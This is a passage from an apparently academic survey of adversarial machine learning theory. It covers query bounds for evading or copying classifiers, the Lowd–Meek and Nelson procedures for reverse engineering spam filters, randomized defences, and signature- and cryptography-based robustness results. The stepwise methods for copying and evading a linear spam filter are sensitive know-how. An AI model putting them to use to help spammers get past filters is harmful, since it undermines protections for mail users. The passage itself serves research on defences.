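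For a straight-line classifier in the plane, the number of queries needed to tell whether a point is vulnerable depends on the shape of the permitted alterations. If they form a diamond around the point, four queries at the corners are enough, because any line that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the centre. If they form a disc, Ashtiani and colleagues prove that no fixed number of queries can settle which points are vulnerable, because the line can always cut off a thin piece of the disc that contains none of the tested points.

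But the difficulty comes almost entirely from requiring the attacker to be perfect. If the attacker may exceed the permitted radius by 1%, querying the 23 corners of a regular polygon that just encloses the disc is enough. A lower bound on the queries a perfect attacker needs can therefore be infinite even when the classifier is very easy to fool.

The paper's main theorem shows how a defender can use an attacker to learn a robust classifier. Suppose a perfect attacker needs only a constant number of queries per point, and queries only inputs it would be allowed to submit as attacks. Suppose also that some rule in the class is completely robust, and that a few examples always suffice to encode a rule in the class that fits a whole sample. The defender can then learn a robust classifier from about $t\log^2 t$ examples, where $t$ is the VC dimension divided by the square of the tolerated error.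 The defender runs the attacker on its own training examples and adds every point the attacker queries to the training set. This attacker cannot fool a rule that labels all of these points correctly, so the problem reduces to ordinary learning.

Ashtiani and colleagues also use the theorem in reverse to argue that if robust learning takes far more data than ordinary learning, then adversarial examples must be hard to find, so the shortage of data may not matter much against attackers with few queries. But according to the 2026 result on optimal VC rates, robust learning takes no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants, so the argument probably applies only to learners that must pick their classifier from the original class. The theorem also rules out only attackers who never miss a vulnerable input, and one who misses 1% of them is just as dangerous in practice.

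### Copying a linear filter

Lowd and Meek (2005) studied an attacker who wants to send a message that a filter blocks. Each alteration to the message has a cost, and the attacker wants a low-cost version that passes. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) restates their definition as follows. If the lowest-cost version that passes has cost $M$, the attacker succeeds by finding a passing version with cost at most $(1+\epsilon)M$. A class of classifiers is "ACRE $\epsilon$-learnable" (ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always succeeds with polynomially many membership queries.

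This fits a spammer better than Głuch and Urbanke's definition does, because a spammer needs one good template, not a rule that works on half of the vulnerable mail. Lower bounds for one task don't carry over to the other.

Lowd and Meek showed that linear classifiers are learnable in this sense, and their method copies the classifier in the process. For the spam filter with 1,000 features, it works roughly as follows.

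1. The attacker starts from one message that the filter blocks and one that passes, and tries mixtures of the two. Each verdict halves the range in which the border must lie. After about twenty messages it has a mixture $x$ just below the threshold, with $w\cdot x = T-c$ for some small $c$.
2. It raises the first feature until the filter blocks the message. If this happens at an increase of $t_1$, then $w_1t_1=c$, so $w_1=c/t_1$. If no increase has this effect, the weight is zero or negative, and the attacker tries lowering the feature instead.
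3. It does the same for every other feature. The value of $c$ stays unknown, but this is harmless, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number gives the same filter.

Twenty halvings narrow a range to about a millionth of its size, so at twenty queries per feature, learning the whole filter to that precision takes about 20,000 queries. Adding one more binary digit to every weight takes 1,000 more queries. Because the attacker can choose the inputs, 20,000 queries replace the million random messages of the PAC bound, about fifty times fewer.

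The counting argument applies here too. With twenty binary digits per weight, there are about $2^{20{,}000}$ possible filters, and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so no method can reliably identify the filter with noticeably fewer than 20,000 answers. This minimum is the defender's guarantee, and it is close to the number of answers the attack needs to copy a linear filter. Anyone who can automate sending mail can collect that many.

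The attacker has to know which features the filter uses and be able to submit any combination of values, which is harder with real filters. A shorter account by the same group, *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), points out that queries must be actual objects such as emails, that constructing an email from feature values is generally difficult, and that answers may be noisy. In a thousand-word message, for instance, a word's frequency can only change in steps of a thousandth, so a binary search can halve the range only about ten times. Halving it twenty times would require a message of about a million words. The provider may also retrain the filter before the attacker has finished. These obstacles make the copy less accurate, but a spammer who only needs to know which words help him most doesn't need precise weights.

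### Evading a classifier without copying it

Nelson and colleagues show that a spammer who only wants one message to pass can often succeed without recovering all 1,000 weights. They consider classifiers whose blocked inputs or passing inputs form a convex region, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. These include linear filters, for which both regions are convex, and detectors that raise an alarm for anything outside a sphere of normal behaviour.

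When the blocked region is convex and the cost of an alteration is a weighted sum of the changes to the features, the attacker can pick a cost $C$ and try every alteration of that cost that changes only one feature, upwards or downwards. For 1,000 features this takes up to 2,000 messages. If the filter blocks all of them, convexity implies that it blocks every alteration of cost up to $C$, including those that change several features. If one message passes, the attacker knows that $C$ is enough and can discard every direction in which the filter blocked a message at that cost. The attacker then adjusts $C$ and repeats.

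If the attacker knows the lowest possible cost to within a factor of a thousand and wants to get within 1% of it, the search takes ten rounds, or at most 20,000 messages. A refined version searches one direction more deeply before returning to the others, which lowers the proven maximum to about 18,000. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer messages than there are features, here 1,000, because at least one direction would remain unexplored and the border could be very close there.

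For a linear filter, the proven reduction in queries from evading rather than copying it is therefore modest. The reduction is much larger for general convex regions, which take exponentially many queries to reconstruct but only polynomially many to evade. A query limit that makes copying impossible may still allow more than enough queries for evasion.

A polynomial number of queries can still be very large. If the passing region is convex and the blocked one isn't, the attacker has to explore the passing region by a random walk, which takes on the order of $D^5$ queries for $D$ features, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features that is $10^{15}$ queries, more than any mail provider would process for one spammer. The number of queries also depends on how the attacker's cost is measured. When the blocked region is convex and the cost is straight-line distance instead of a sum of changes,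 getting close to the optimum can take exponentially many queries, because a ball, like the disc in the plane, has no corners to test. A defender can't rely on this difficulty, because the cost measure depends on what the attacker is doing. For a spammer who pads a message, the cost is roughly the number of words added, which is a sum of changes and therefore the easier case for the attacker.

Every query is a slightly altered copy of the message that the attacker wants to send, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer.

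### What a defender can learn, an attacker can copy

These methods depend on the shape of the classifier, but Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, give an argument that depends only on how the defender chose the classifier. Suppose the defender chose $f$ from a class that some algorithm learns efficiently, meaning that for every distribution of inputs and labels, the algorithm comes close to the best classifier in the class using only polynomially many examples and polynomial time. Then an attacker who sees enough of $f$'s verdicts can copy $f$ as accurately as they like.

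The proof treats $f$ as the ground truth in a new learning problem. The attacker draws inputs from the distribution $D$ and records $f$'s output on each. Since $f$ belongs to the class, the best classifier in the class makes no errors on this problem. The attacker then runs the defender's learning algorithm on these examples and, with high probability, gets a classifier that disagrees with $f$ on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs.

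The attacker's problem is easier than the defender's. The filter's verdicts fit a linear rule exactly, so a number of examples of order $d/\epsilon$ is enough to learn them, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The defender has to learn from real mail, which no linear rule fits perfectly, and the usual worst-case number is then of order $d/\epsilon^2$. For the spam filter and $\epsilon=0.001$, this is a million examples for the attacker and a billion for the defender. The defender may also have paid people to label its training data, whereas the attacker gets its labels from the filter.

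Vorobeychik and Li tried this on Enron email. They trained a spam filter, had it classify a sample of messages, and gave the results to an attacker, who used the same algorithm to train a copy. The results largely agreed with the theorem for two common methods, naive Bayes and support vector machines. The copies were considerably better for support vector machines, which also worked better for the defender.

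This is consistent with the finding that some convex regions are exponentially hard to reconstruct, because convex regions don't form a learnable class. Given any number of points on a circle, a polygon with some of them as corners contains its corners and none of the other points. Convex regions can therefore label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way, so their VC dimension is infinite. In the worst case, a defender couldn't learn them from a limited number of examples either.

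The theorem guarantees agreement with $f$ on ordinary inputs, but an attacker trying to evade $f$ needs the rare inputs on which $f$ is wrong. If $f$ has error 0.001, the ground truth $h$ disagrees with $f$ on one message in a thousand, so $h$ counts as a copy with $\epsilon=0.001$ even though it reproduces none of $f$'s errors. An attacker who can judge messages by reading them already has $h$ without querying $f$. To be sure of capturing most of the errors, the attacker needs a copy that disagrees with $f$ much less often than $f$ is wrong. Getting the disagreement down to 0.0001 takes about ten million verdicts from $f$ in the worst case.

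The same difference explains how nearest-neighbour classifiers can be easy to copy on ordinary inputs and still have a large query complexity. When the two lines are far enough apart, "choose the closer line" agrees with the classifier almost everywhere, but an attacker who knows this rule still doesn't know where the gaps are. For a linear filter, the 20,000 chosen queries avoid this problem because they recover the weights, which also determine the errors. An approximate copy can also be useful if attacks on it transfer to the target, but whether they do has to be measured rather than proved.

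The defender's side of the argument is also limited, because the theorem requires an algorithm that succeeds for every classifier in the class and every distribution, and nobody has such a guarantee for large neural networks. A company that has successfully trained one knows that its algorithm could learn the labels in its data, but not that the algorithm could learn the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. It would be surprising if the algorithm usually failed at this, but the theorem doesn't rule out that possibility.

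### Classifiers that switch at random

Vorobeychik and Li prove a weaker result for defenders who train several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. The attacker now sees a mixture of verdicts, and no single classifier can match all of them. With two classifiers that disagree on a fraction $\Delta$ of inputs, where the defender uses one of them with probability $p$, the best copy disagrees with the verdicts on a fraction

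$$\Delta\,\min(p,\,1-p).$$

The attacker's unavoidable error is largest, at $\Delta/2$, when the defender chooses between the two classifiers with an even coin toss. Here $\Delta$ is the share of mail on which they disagree, which is small if both are accurate. If each has error 0.001, they disagree on at most 0.002 of the mail, so the attacker's unavoidable error is at most 0.001. With any number of classifiers, it is at most twice the error of the worst one, so the defender can hide more than that only by using classifiers that make more mistakes.

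The Enron experiments show the same trade-off. The defender split the features into two sets, trained a filter on each, and used the two filters equally often. This made copying harder when the training sets were small, but with more training data the filters became more alike and the advantage faded. The theorem also assumes that the attacker uses a single classifier as its copy. A spammer who sends the same message several times will notice that the verdict varies, and may accept a message that gets through half the time.

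### What the defender has to keep from the attacker

In the copying theorem, the attacker is in a similar position to the defender. The attacker knows the class and the algorithm, has ordinary inputs, and can get as many verdicts as it needs to learn the classifier. To avoid being copied, a defender needs an advantage over the attacker in at least one of these.

A defender can keep some information secret from the attacker. Głuch and Urbanke's bounds all depend on a training sample, or random choices during training, that the attacker doesn't know. A mail provider can also use information that senders never see, such as how often other customers have deleted mail from the same address. An attacker who learns from messages alone is then missing part of the classifier's input.

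The defender may have data that the attacker lacks. A hospital's scans or an insurer's claims are hard to obtain, and Vorobeychik and Li's proof, as it stands, doesn't cover an attacker without typical inputs. This advantage is smaller when the attacker can make up its own inputs. For example, the binary searches on the spam filter need only two real messages to start.

The provider can instead limit the number of queries. The limit has to be lower than the number an attack needs, not just lower than the number assumed in a proof about one method of copying. For the linear filter, a limit of 100,000 queries would prevent an attacker from learning the filter from random mail to an accuracy of 0.001 in the worst case, but it would still be five times the number needed to recover the weights.

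### What a linear bound is worth in money

When the lower bound on queries is of order $m$ or $d$, the attacker must pay at least that order of queries times the price per query. The following figures assume an illustrative price of one dollar per thousand queries and omit constants, which the theory often doesn't supply.

| Task | Queries | Cost at the illustrative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the damage on the simplified spheres, $d=500$ (order $d$) | 500 | $0.50 |
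| Least that can guarantee near-optimal evasion, 1,000 features | 1,000 | $1 |
| Copying the linear spam filter | 20,000 | $20 |
| Nearly all the damage to a nearest-neighbour classifier on two lines, a million training examples (order $m$) | 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Copying the spam filter from ordinary mail, disagreement 0.0001 | 10,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Near-optimal evasion when only the passing region is convex, 1,000 features | $10^{15}$ | $1 trillion |

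A price ten times higher or lower would change little. Only the attack in the last row costs more than anyone could afford, and that figure is for one particular method, not a proven minimum. The other attacks cost at most $10,000, which would not deter an attacker who expects to gain much more.

Many services don't charge for queries. A spammer's test account, for example, is free, but the provider limits how fast he can send. At one message a minute per account, 20,000 queries take two weeks with one account and a day and a half with ten.

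Raising the linear bounds also takes the defender a lot of work. Labelling a million training examples by hand takes about 1,400 hours. At the illustrative rate, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on that many examples forces the attacker to spend on the order of $1,000, and only if the attacker wants nearly all of the damage. Doubling the training set doubles both the labelling time and the attacker's spending. Głuch and Urbanke write that a practical defence with a query complexity exponential in $d$ would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness. Their closest example is nearest-neighbour classification of the two spheres. If the bound of order $m$ also held there, the attacker might need a number of queries exponential in $d$, but only because the defender might need exponentially many training examples.

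## Attackers limited in computing time

The attackers in the last two sections had unlimited computing time, and a defender usually had to double its own work to double theirs. Cryptographers can do much better when an attacker's computing time is limited, because adding a few bits to a key can make an attack infeasible. Garg and colleagues constructed a classifier that gains the same advantage, but for an unusual task in which every input carries a digital signature.

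### The security game

In Garg and colleagues' game, a challenger trains $f$ and draws a fresh example $(x,y)$. The attacker queries $f$ and returns an input $x'$. The attacker also sees the correct label $y$ and may draw more examples from $D$.

The attacker wins if $x'$ differs from $x$ in at most $b$ positions and $f$ gives $x'$ a label other than $y$, the label of the original input. The classifier may also output a special symbol, $\star$, to report tampering. This output defeats the attack if the attacker changed the input, but counts as an error if the attacker returned $x$ unchanged. Without the second rule, a classifier that rejected everything would be perfectly secure.

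An attacker who changes nothing wins whenever $f$ makes an ordinary mistake, so no defence can push the attacker's success rate below $f$'s ordinary error rate $\alpha$. Garg and colleagues call a classifier computationally robust with risk $\alpha$ if every polynomial-time attacker wins with probability at most $\alpha$ plus a negligible amount, meaning one that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every $c$ as the input size $n$ grows. An attacker with unlimited time wins whenever a suitable $x'$ exists. Limiting computing time is useful only if this attacker wins more often than polynomial-time attackers do.

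If training takes polynomial time and examples are easy to generate, the challenger's part of the game also takes only polynomial time. Anyone who claims to have broken the classifier can then prove it by playing the game and winning too often.

### Signing every input

Suppose a filter $f$ has error 0.001, but an attacker can nearly always fool it by changing 20 bits of a message. Garg and colleagues leave $f$ unchanged and wrap a signature check around it.

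A digital signature scheme uses a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can compute a short string, the signature, for any message, and anybody can check it with the verification key. Without the signing key, nobody should be able to sign a new message in a reasonable time, even after seeing signatures on other messages. Cryptographers can build such schemes from any one-way function, a function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

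The simplest design uses one key pair for all messages. Each input is a message $x$ with a signature $\sigma$ on it. The new classifier checks the signature, outputs $\star$ if the check fails, and otherwise outputs $f(x)$. An attacker who changes the message needs a new signature.

This design would work as engineering, but it doesn't fit the definition of a learning problem. The classifier needs the verification key, and a learner is supposed to receive only examples. If the designer could give the learner extra information, he could give it a robust classifier, and there would be nothing left to learn. Also, only the holder of the signing key can generate examples, whereas Garg and colleagues want a distribution that anyone can sample from.

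They solve both problems by creating a fresh key pair for every message and sending the verification key $v$ along with it. But this opens a new line of attack. The attacker can create a key pair of its own, sign the altered message with it, and put its own verification key in place of $v$. To prevent this, the construction stores $v$ in an error-correcting code, which adds so much redundancy that a decoder recovers the original key even after many bits have changed. The complete input is

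$$(x,\ \sigma,\ [v]),$$

where $[v]$ is the encoded key. The classifier decodes $[v]$, checks $\sigma$ against $x$, and outputs $f(x)$ or $\star$.

For example, suppose the verification key is 256 bits long and the signature is 512 bits long. The code expands the key to 10,240 bits and decodes it correctly if at most 1,024 of them have changed. The attacker can change up to 1,024 bits of the whole input.

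| What the attacker changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the signature | The classifier outputs $f(x)$ as before, or $\star$ |
| 20 bits of the message | The old signature no longer fits, so the classifier outputs $\star$ |
| The message, the signature and part of the encoded key | The decoder still recovers the old key, so a signature made with the attacker's own key fails |
| The message and the signature, at most 532 bits in all | The attack succeeds if the new signature is valid under the old key |

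Only the last option can work, and it requires forging a signature. The proof converts any attacker who beats the base rate into a forger of about the same speed. An attacker with unlimited time tries all $2^{512}$ possible signatures until one passes the check. One must pass, because the holder of the signing key could have produced it. So the polynomial-time attacker wins about one time in a thousand, when $f$ was already wrong, and the unlimited attacker wins nearly always.

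In the general theorem, the encoded key has $n$ bits, and the defence withstands a number of changes equal to a constant fraction of $n$. An attacker with unlimited time needs only as many changes as it takes to fool $f$, plus the length of one signature, which grows like a power of $\log n$. Signatures this short require the stronger than usual assumption that inverting some one-way function takes exponential time.

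### A classifier that has to give a label

A rejection isn't a loss for the defender in this game, but someone who flips one bit in every message can make this classifier reject them all. Some classifiers also can't refuse to answer. Garg and colleagues give the example of software that reads traffic signs, which has to decide in real time even if the picture looks suspicious.

They therefore give another construction that always outputs 0 or 1. Each input contains an encoded message, an encoded verification key and $n$ copies of one short string. The string is a valid signature on the message if the label is 1, and a random string that is not a valid signature if the label is 0. Both labels are equally common. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one of the $n$ copies is valid.

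To turn a 1 into a 0, the attacker would have to spoil every copy, which takes at least $n$ changes and exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes one valid signature in one of the copies. An unlimited attacker can find one by search, but a polynomial-time attacker can't forge one. The classifier therefore makes no errors without an attack and almost none against a polynomial-time attacker. An unlimited attacker can make it misclassify every input labelled 0, so it is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than random guessing.

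In this version the label does not depend on the content of the message, and the whole task is checking signatures. The result also depends on the definition of an error. An input with one valid signature and $n-1$ invalid ones never occurs naturally, so the distribution assigns it no correct label. It counts as an error only because Garg and colleagues compare the output with the label of the original input.

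### Who signs the inputs

The signature wrapper works for nearly any classifier of digital inputs, but it doesn't make the classifier itself harder to fool. All the protection comes from an integrity check that an engineer could add to any communication channel. The check doesn't help when a camera photographs a stop sign, because the light reaching the camera carries no signature, and an attacker who puts a sticker on the sign acts before anyone could sign anything. Garg and colleagues accept that their task might look ad hoc. They argue that it matters because nobody had previously proved that hardness could help robust learning, and they leave natural problems such as image classification open.

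Mail programs and cameras could sign what they send, but the protection would depend on who holds the keys. In Garg and colleagues' construction, anyone may create a key pair, so a spammer who pads his own advertisement can sign the padded version with a fresh key and pass the check. The game rules this out only because a new key takes more changes than the budget $b$ allows, and that budget doesn't limit someone who writes the whole input. The construction protects an honest sender's message from people who alter it on the way, but it doesn't stop spammers, malware authors or loan applicants, who write their own inputs. A provider could accept keys only from senders it trusts, but it would then be classifying senders instead of messages.

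Another drawback of ordinary signatures is that any change invalidates them, even a harmless one such as compressing a photograph. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures, intended for text from language models, that remain valid after small changes to the message. These would offer limited protection against adversarial examples, because an attacker could also make small changes without invalidating the signature, and such changes are often enough to fool $f$. The designer would need a signature that tolerates compression but not the attacker's changes, and distinguishing the two is close to the original problem.

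### Why a gap requires hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose that attackers with unlimited time beat some classifier with probability $\beta$, that polynomial-time attackers beat it with probability at most $\alpha$, and that $\beta - \alpha$ is at least one over some polynomial in $n$. Suppose also that a program can efficiently generate examples and measure the distance between two inputs. Then the classifier yields puzzles that are hard to solve.

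A program generates a puzzle by playing the challenger. It trains $f$, draws an example $(x,y)$, and writes the question "is there an input within $b$ changes of $x$ that $f$ labels differently from $y$?" as a logical formula. Any solution to the formula is an adversarial example. At least a fraction $\beta$ of these formulas have a solution, but no polynomial-time algorithm finds one in more than a fraction $\alpha$ of cases.

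To make the puzzles harder, the program bundles many formulas and requires solutions to a share of them halfway between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, it requires solutions to 30%. Almost exactly half the formulas in a large bundle have solutions, so enough solutions nearly always exist, but any efficient solver must fail noticeably often. Requiring solutions to many bundles at once makes the solver's chance of success negligible.

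All of these puzzles belong to NP, the class of problems whose solutions an efficient program can check. A gap between the two kinds of attacker therefore requires some NP problems to be hard on average, not just in rare worst cases, when an efficient program generates the instances. Without such problems, polynomial-time attackers would find adversarial examples almost as often as they exist.

Hardness on average is probably weaker than what cryptographers need. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) explain that a one-way function requires someone to generate a hard puzzle together with its solution, but the challenger doesn't know the solutions to its own puzzles. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational robustness implies one-way functions.

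For real image classifiers, it is hard to tell whether such a gap exists. Garg and colleagues point out that some trained classifiers seem to resist the attacks tried so far, whereas certification methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists within some distance, give weaker guarantees. The difference could be due to adversarial examples that exist but are hard to find, but it could equally be that the proof methods are too crude or that nobody has tried the right attack. The failure of one attack does not show that others would fail, and cryptographers trust that a problem is hard only after many people have worked on it for years.

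### Inputs whose parts are independent

For one broad family of tasks, a limit on computing time gives much less. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, consider inputs with $n$ positions that are statistically independent of each other, such as a string of random bits, and count the positions that the attacker changes. If $f$ has error $\mu$, a polynomial-time attacker can raise its error to $\rho$ with an average of at most

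$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

changes. For a fixed $\mu$ this grows only like $\sqrt n$, so the attacker needs to alter a smaller and smaller share of the input as inputs get longer.

The attack goes through the positions in order. At each one, the attacker fills in the remaining positions at random many times to estimate the probability that the finished input is in the error set $E(f)$. At the start this probability is $\mu$. If some value at the current position would raise the probability by at least a small amount $\tau$, the attacker uses that value. If the existing value would lower the probability by at least $\tau$, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't. Otherwise the attacker keeps the existing value.

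Each replacement raises the probability by about $\tau$ on average, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes only about $1/\tau$ changes. The positions it leaves alone each move the probability up or down by less than $\tau$. These moves don't lower the probability on average, and they mostly cancel like the steps of a random walk, adding up to about $\tau\sqrt n$. If $\tau$ is somewhat smaller than $\mu/\sqrt n$, they are unlikely to bring the probability from its initial value $\mu$ down to 0. Once every position has its final value, the input either is an error or isn't, so the probability must be 0 or 1, and since it rarely reaches 0, it usually ends at 1.

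This doesn't contradict the signature construction, because a signature depends on the message and the key, so the positions aren't independent. When all positions are independent, values that can occur separately can also occur together, so a classifier has no pattern that would reveal tampering. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody can extend the attack to dependent positions, but only if the later positions are redrawn to match each change. An attacker who starts from a finished message can't rely on this, because the later positions are already fixed.

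The bound is informative for long inputs and large initial errors. If a picture has a million independent black or white pixels and the classifier gets one picture in ten wrong, the attacker can raise the error to 99% by changing 46,000 pixels on average, less than 5% of the picture. For a filter with 1,000 features and an initial error of 0.1%, however, the bound is 146,000 changes, far more than there are features. With 1,000 features, the bound falls below 1,000 changes only if the initial error is above about 15%.

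Adversarial examples still exist at the lower error rate. If the 1,000 features are independent, McDiarmid's inequality implies that 99% of inputs are within about 107 feature changes of any error set with probability 0.001. In 2018 it was still possible that polynomial-time attackers couldn't find these examples. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) covers these smaller error sets, such as those with probability $1/n$, and according to its title gives optimal bounds. If those bounds match the known ones for existence, limiting an attacker's computing time can increase the number of changes needed by at most a constant factor when the classifier is accurate and the features are independent.

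The parts of real inputs depend on each other. Messages that contain "password" are more likely to contain "account", and neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Garg and colleagues also note that the attack does not cover other ways to measure a change, such as the largest change to any one pixel. The theorem therefore rules out a general method of gaining robustness from computational hardness, but does not settle whether hardness can make classifiers of mail or photographs robust.

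A polynomial-time attack can also be far too expensive to carry out. The proof requires the attacker on the million-pixel picture to estimate probabilities to within about one part in a hundred million. With ordinary sampling, a single estimate takes around $10^{15}$ random completions, and the attacker needs the output of $f$ and a correct label for each one. If a thousand queries cost a dollar, for example, the queries to $f$ for the first estimate alone would cost a trillion dollars. A real attacker would take shortcuts, but a limit on queries may well stop an attack that a polynomial-time limit allows.

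Independence is a much more natural assumption for training data, because the standard theory already treats training examples as independent draws. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody use the same procedure for poisoning, in which the attacker replaces some of the training examples. Suppose a learner gets a million examples and, over random training sets, would misclassify a particular message one time in ten. A polynomial-time attacker can raise this to 99% by replacing about 46,000 examples with correctly labeled ones. The result holds for any distribution of messages and any deterministic polynomial-time learner, so the defender can't avoid it by signing the contents of messages or choosing a better algorithm. The attack would be far too slow to be practical, though, because each random completion is now a whole training set on which the attacker has to train a model.

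### Looking for hardness elsewhere

The clearest recent use of the same idea is outside classification. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) describes an algorithm, published in 2022, that estimates the number of distinct items in a long data stream without storing them all. If an attacker can see the algorithm's memory and has unlimited time, no algorithm that uses much less memory than $n$, the number of possible items, can guarantee a close estimate. If the attacker can't solve a certain problem from lattice-based cryptography, the 2022 algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of $n^{\varepsilon}$ for any small constant $\varepsilon$. For a million possible items and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is a factor of about four. Limiting the attacker's computing time therefore allows a guarantee that would otherwise be impossible, though a coarse one.

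Other researchers look for computational hardness in the network itself, which would remove the need for a signature. In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025) ask how hard it is to find two inputs for which a simple network gives the same outputs. Even if this is hard, it would protect a classifier only indirectly. Collisions are hard to find only when a network has many outputs, because a filter with two possible labels gives thousands of messages the same label. Attackers also have a different goal, which is to find an input close to a given one that gets the wrong label.

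*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) tests a detector that relies on a secret string of bits. In experiments on three collections of small images, attackers who knew the design but not the bits reduced its detection accuracy to 84–90%, while the full detector reached 97–98% against attacks not aimed at it. The protection depends on attackers not knowing the bits, and the experiments don't show that finding them would take a long time. The accuracy is also far below cryptographic standards. If a signature scheme accepted one forgery in ten, a forger would need only about ten tries to succeed.

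*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves more generally that every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools all defenders with sufficiently fewer resources than the attacker. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for photographs, so Garg and colleagues' question about natural images still appears to be open, seven years after they asked it.

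### When the defender runs out of time

Limited computing time also affects defenders, and training a robust classifier may be harder than attacking an ordinary one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, consider four reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computing time, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. They argue against the data explanation because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. They also construct a task where computing time is the obstacle.

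In this task, the inputs from both classes look like random noise in almost every direction. The classes are far apart in a few hidden directions, but even there many of their averages match those of noise. A simple linear rule separates the classes as long as nobody tampers with the inputs. A robust rule also exists, and a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to find it. But a learner that uses the data only through averages, such as the fraction of spam that contains a given word, would need exponentially many averages. Most common training methods work this way, including gradient descent for neural networks. The proof doesn't cover nearest-neighbour classifiers, although Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for them too.

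A few months later, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption. Degwekar and colleagues noticed that the efficient robust classifier for this newer task tolerates only a constant number of changed bits, however long the input is. Their construction can tolerate changes to an eighth of all bits and needs only one-way functions.

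It relies on a keyed function $F_k$, whose values look random to anyone without the key $k$. The inputs for the two labels are

$$\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,F_k(x))\bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bigl(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x,\,1-F_k(x))\bigr),$$

where $x$ is a random string and "Encode" is an error-correcting code. The first bit gives away the label, so an ordinary learner only has to read it. An attacker overwrites that bit, which takes one change and no computation worth mentioning. A classifier that has the key can still decode the rest and check whether the last bit equals $F_k(x)$. A learner without the key would have to predict the values of $F_k$ and can't do noticeably better than guessing. The limit on computing time works entirely in the attacker's favour here.

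Degwekar and colleagues also replace $F_k$ with a function that no polynomial-time program can compute more accurately than by guessing. In the resulting task, no efficient classifier is robust, even if the defender knows everything about the distribution, although a slow robust classifier exists.

Garg and colleagues combine such a task with their signatures. If every input carries a signature, an attacker can't change the first bit without forging a new signature, so the defender can still read the label from that bit. In the combined task, an attacker with unlimited time can almost always fool any classifier that a polynomial-time algorithm learns, but the wrapped classifier resists all polynomial-time attackers. The defender detects altered inputs by checking their signatures, without learning to recognise them by their content.

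A limit on the size of the classifier can also hurt the defender. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (2020) constructs a task for which a small robust classifier exists if the defender knows during training how the attacker will measure the size of a change, but no small classifier is robust if someone chooses the measure after training. A spam filter is closer to the second case, because a provider can only guess which changes the next spammer will find easy to make.

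All these tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues argue that natural ones are probably different. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but no polynomial-time algorithm can learn one, then one-way functions exist. With some additional properties, the task also yields a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification contained a cryptographic scheme. They optimistically conclude that whenever a natural task has an efficient robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can find it, and that researchers haven't discovered the algorithm yet.

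The conclusion depends on a strict definition of hardness and on how many examples the learner may use. The definition counts a task as hard to learn robustly only if a single efficient attacker defeats every classifier that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn. If each learned classifier needs a different attack, the theorem does not apply, and the task might be hard without yielding any cryptography. The argument also allows the learner any polynomial number of examples. For ordinary learning, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) derives computational limits from NP-hardness, without cryptographic assumptions, when the number of examples is also taken into account. A defender with limited time and a fixed set of labelled mail could therefore be unable to train a robust filter even if the optimistic conclusion is right.

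## How the two kinds of assumption are related

Learning can be hard for two reasons, which correspond to learning-limited and computation-limited attackers. The learner may have too few examples to determine the answer, or it may have enough examples but no fast way to compute it from them.

### Too few examples or too little time

The one-word mail from the first section is hard to learn because information is missing, so a faster computer doesn't help. The proof uses only counting and no unproven assumptions.

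A keyed function, like the one in Degwekar and colleagues' construction, is hard to learn because of the computation required, even when the attacker has enough examples. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the function labels each input 0 or 1. There are $2^{256}$ candidate functions, and each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 300 examples, the chance that any wrong key still fits is about $2^{-44}$, or one in 18 trillion. The examples therefore determine the function, and an attacker with unlimited time can find it by trying every key. Nobody has found a fast method or proved that none exists.

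Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, illustrate the difference with two ways of sending secret messages. For a one-time pad, two people meet and copy out a long table of random bits. The sender later flips each bit of the message if the next bit in the table is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the next bit is 0. Each bit sent is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was, so an eavesdropper learns nothing from it, however long she computes.

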